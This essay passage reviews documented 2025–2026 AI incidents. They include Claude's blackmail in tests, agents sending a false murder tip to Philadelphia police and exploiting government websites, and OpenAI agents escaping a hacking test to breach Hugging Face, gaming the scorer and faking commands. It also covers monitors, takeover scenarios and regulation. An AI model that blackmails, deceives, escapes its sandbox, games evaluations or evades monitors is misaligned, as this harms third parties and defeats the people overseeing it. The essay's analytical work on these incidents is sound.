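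Anthropic's earlier work provides some evidence that the model was not just playing along with a fiction. In one version of the 2025 experiment, the researchers told Claude to decide whether the situation was a test before it acted. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real, the opposite of what one would expect if it had only been playing along. This suggests that artificial tests are more likely to understate the danger than to exaggerate it. However, the evidence is weaker than it seems, because what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

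Anthropic also defends these scenarios as a way to find specific failures that developers can measure and guard against. In a summer 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described simulations in which models concealed changes or interfered with the records and people meant to check them.

Anthropic now attributes the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If this explanation is correct, the sceptics were largely right that the model's apparent goal came from a role it had picked up from its training text. Blackmail would still harm its target even if the model were playing a role. Anthropic's claim to have removed the behaviour is also difficult to verify with test scenarios, because newer models may recognise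 them.

### Unsanctioned actions on real websites

Incidents on the live internet avoid some of these doubts because they affect real people, whether or not the model treats them as real. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs. Digital Trends attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented online personas to push malicious code into a real software project. It did this by itself, whereas GPT-4 had needed a researcher to pass on a single lie.

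The institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, about one in five, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. These were hacking tests, so the rate can't be applied to office work.

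Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers incidents closer to everyday use. It describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites and servers: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

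The sensitive form was a Philadelphia police form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send in information about unsolved killings. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 came to the page on 18 July, during a test in which it had to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes Claude's message, which said that it might have information about a case and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Claude left the name and contact fields empty.

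The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The message was an attempt at deception, but no hidden motive is needed to explain it. Claude seems to have treated a real murder inquiry as practice material. The page was built for tips, so sending one was the obvious example task, and Claude had no true information to send. Most of the other cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The false tip fits that description less well, because the public accounts mention no obstacle.

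Anthropic took a long time to notice. It began reviewing transcripts in July, but it started with cybersecurity tests and looked first for incidents as serious as the break-ins before widening the search to milder cases (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). That order was sensible for finding the worst incidents, but it left a false statement about a murder in police records for weeks. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

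The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. Going by the dates, it took 81 days, which is closer to three months. In 2023 a researcher read each of GPT-4's messages before the TaskRabbit worker saw it, whereas in Philadelphia the website's spam filter was the only safeguard that worked in time.

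Anthropic has since said it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that a new monitoring tool reliably catches such actions. The tool blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. As Rijo points out, the company investigated itself and did not disclose how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs involved the behaviour. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether Claude is getting better at stopping when it should.

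## Disasters, misuse and whether governments kept up

Regulating AI by trial and error depends on a useful warning coming before any "truly catastrophic" disaster. Piper's 2018 article suggested that such a warning might not come, because a capable system could hide its abilities.

Even a clear warning may not lead to an international agreement. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released very little radiation and led to major reforms in the United States but no treaty. After the Chernobyl explosion spread fallout across Europe in 1986, governments agreed two binding conventions within five months. This was easier because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could draft them, whereas AI has no comparable agency.

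In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) dismissed the hope that smaller disasters would bring AI safety campaigners "easy, free support". According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a warning shot has to surprise people, lead them to blame AI, and turn them against further AI development. The cyberattack of July 2026 is the best test so far.

### The attack on Hugging Face

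On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. A system of AI agents had run the whole attack, but the company did not know which model powered the agents. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also reported.

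OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The models had no direct internet access, but they got out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages.

Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, gained administrator access to a cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used leaked credentials to enter accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. That limited the damage, since a corrupted model could have reached everyone who downloaded it.

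At OpenAI's request, the research firms METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 had joined the attack, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

The investigators also found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce an answer to any of the problems, but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. This corrected OpenAI's first account, in July, that the agents were after the test's solutions. Ajeya Cotra, Piper's co-author on Planned Obsolescence, was one of the investigators. Cotra (2026) wrote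 in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 7 percent of the transcripts they studied contained faked commands, in which the agent appeared to run one command while it ran another in the background. The faked commands were aimed at software, but people would read the same records.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents overloaded the package service, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

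OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July. Three days earlier, Forlini reports, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The attack, like the incidents before it, was small enough to learn from, but OpenAI had not learned enough from the earlier ones.

OpenAI has since restricted network access for its research systems and extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. The monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because these agents discussed their plans at length. The monitoring would be less reliable against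 agents that had learned to falsify their written reasoning.

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

### How much of a warning it was

Cotra called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last clear one. Compared with the cheating by AI models known six months earlier, she thought it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within about six months, frontier agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed them more of its work. Her percentage is a personal judgement, and a hidden operation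 would still be a long way from control of a company or a country. Her stronger point is that these agents made little effort to hide from people, and later ones might try harder.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gave a calmer assessment, in which the speed and autonomy were new but the hacking techniques were not. Familiar precautions therefore still help with defence, but OpenAI had failed to take enough of them.

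A warning also has to become public. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) described another case in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI had apparently known for months without disclosing it. The Hugging Face attack became public quickly because the victim noticed it and told people.

The incident surprised even one of its investigators, and nobody disputes that AI agents carried it out. Its effect on attitudes to AI development is less clear. Both companies concluded that defenders need to use more AI, which can encourage investment as easily as restraint. Still, the reaction was stronger than the "collective shrug" that, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, greeted earlier signs of danger in laboratory tests. Company employees published their open letter a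 week after OpenAI's disclosure, and company leaders then called for a slowdown.

*Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, argues that governments don't need a deadly disaster before they act, because politicians who understand that AI could kill them too will treat it like the threat of war. Its best example is nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before anyone had detonated one. But those governments responded first by building the bomb, so fear of a technology can also start a race to develop it.

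### Piper and Merchant on who is in control

Piper (2026) argued on 8 September, in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, that even after such an attack AI companies intend to have people watch their models less closely. OpenAI and Anthropic want AI to do most of the work of developing better AI. People would read AI-written reports about AI-run experiments, and there would be too few people to check much else.

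Her evidence comes largely from the companies. OpenAI had said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It had also reported that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Piper thought the public would try to stop the companies if it understood this, and she wanted governments to regulate them.

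Later evidence supports her account of the direction. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to the company's own use of AI, as invertedpassion (2026) notes in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*. Her title goes further than the evidence. The companies plan to automate research, and they hope to keep control by having software watch the models and alert people to problems. OpenAI added this kind of oversight after the attack, but it amounts to control only if the software catches the problems that matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that handing power to AI is a bad solution but have no better one.

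Four days after Piper's article, the technology journalist Brian Merchant responded to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who said that almost everyone at the leading labs saw a decent chance of AI killing everybody by the end of the decade. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) told readers not to worry about rogue AI. He argued that the danger comes from companies that build tools for surveillance and for replacing workers, and that AI systems do harm because people have "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". He has also accused the industry of "doom marketing", by which he means using talk of extinction to make its products seem powerful.

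Merchant is right that OpenAI was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, since its staff turned off the safeguards and let the tests resume. But nobody at OpenAI directed the agents to attack another company, and OpenAI found out a week late. Describing AI as doing only what people direct it to do leaves out what worried the investigators. Merchant and Piper agree more about the remedy, since both want the public to restrain the companies. But a law written only with Merchant's concerns in mind might do little about what happens inside a company's own research systems.

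### A head start for defenders

OpenAI's agents attacked without anyone asking them to, but the show's question about "social technology" concerned people who misuse AI on purpose. The clearest attempt to prepare for such people began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. It gave the model to a small group of partners, including major technology companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The partners could repair such flaws before other people had a model able to find them.

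Independent tests supported part of Anthropic's case. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute found a significant improvement in simulated attacks that required many steps. IAPS, a policy institute, urged governments in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* to treat the model as a national security risk. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks and had been released without causing a catastrophe.

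In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which separated finding a flaw from writing a program that exploits it. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend on exploitation. Its gain in finding flaws was unclear, because partners had also spent much more on searching, and a larger search finds more flaws with any good model. The exploitation result supports Anthropic's caution, since attackers need exploits, but it's still unclear how much the model itself helped defenders.

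The head start was short. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. If the trend Epoch measured continued, other developers would have reached the level of Mythos Preview by about November. Large software companies can fix many flaws in that time, but hospitals and small firms that rarely update their systems may not install the fixes.

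Safeguards can also get in a defender's way. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests because these contained real attack commands. It turned instead to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model it could run on its own machines, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready in advance, but did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. OpenAI has since admitted the company to its programme for trusted defenders, though such programmes work much better if defenders join before an attack.

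No AI-enabled catastrophe has happened since the interview, but that is weak evidence that defences are adequate. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

### From attention to binding rules

Piper said on The Ezra Klein Show in March 2023 that she had become more optimistic that regulators could be "on the ball" with AI. If that meant paying attention, she was right, though the attention rose and fell. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described how public discussion of extinction had faded after 2023. By September dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere were calling for new safety rules, as Thompson (2026) reported in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*.

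The European Union has gone furthest in legislating on AI. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

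These powers came more than three years after the episode, and the first cases could be difficult. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was a prototype OpenAI never intended to release, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Act might not apply to some of the most dangerous systems until a company tries to sell them.

In the United States, Piper's hope looked well founded for a while. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. But executive orders can be issued and revoked more quickly than laws can be passed, and President Donald Trump revoked this one in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

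Trump's statements on AI varied in autumn 2026. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the national intelligence director, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

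His government had nonetheless intervened that summer, when export controls took two Anthropic models off the market for several weeks and officials' findings delayed an OpenAI release. So the federal government can stop a model, but no general federal law specifies in advance which tests a model must pass. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI, but Congress has not passed it.

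Britain has expertise in AI but no dedicated AI law. Its AI Security Institute has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023 and found some of the year's most worrying behaviour. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to Burnham's office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. The compact is still a proposal, and such principles would not by themselves bind companies.

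Piper was right that governments would take AI more seriously, but too hopeful if she expected them to keep pace with the technology. Outside Europe, the strongest measures have mostly been temporary or improvised.

### Competition with China

Trump's condition about China is the usual argument against stricter rules, and the race is close enough to make it a serious one. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good. Their examples, according to The Record, included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American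 open models.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues the opposite, that when each country drops its safeguards to get ahead, all of them become less safe. Its claim that racing "guarantees" shared vulnerability is too strong, since a country can race and still test its models. But the usual argument for racing also depends on China not restraining itself, and there are signs that it might.

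China introduced binding rules for public chatbots in August 2023, mostly about content. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported. The same month an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Neither the announcement nor the essay limits what a Chinese lab can train today.

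The short gap between the two countries also limits how long a restricted release can work. If Chinese developers match an American model within months and publish the weights, anyone can run a comparable model without the American company's safeguards. Project Glasswing could give defenders time, but American rules alone could not make it last.
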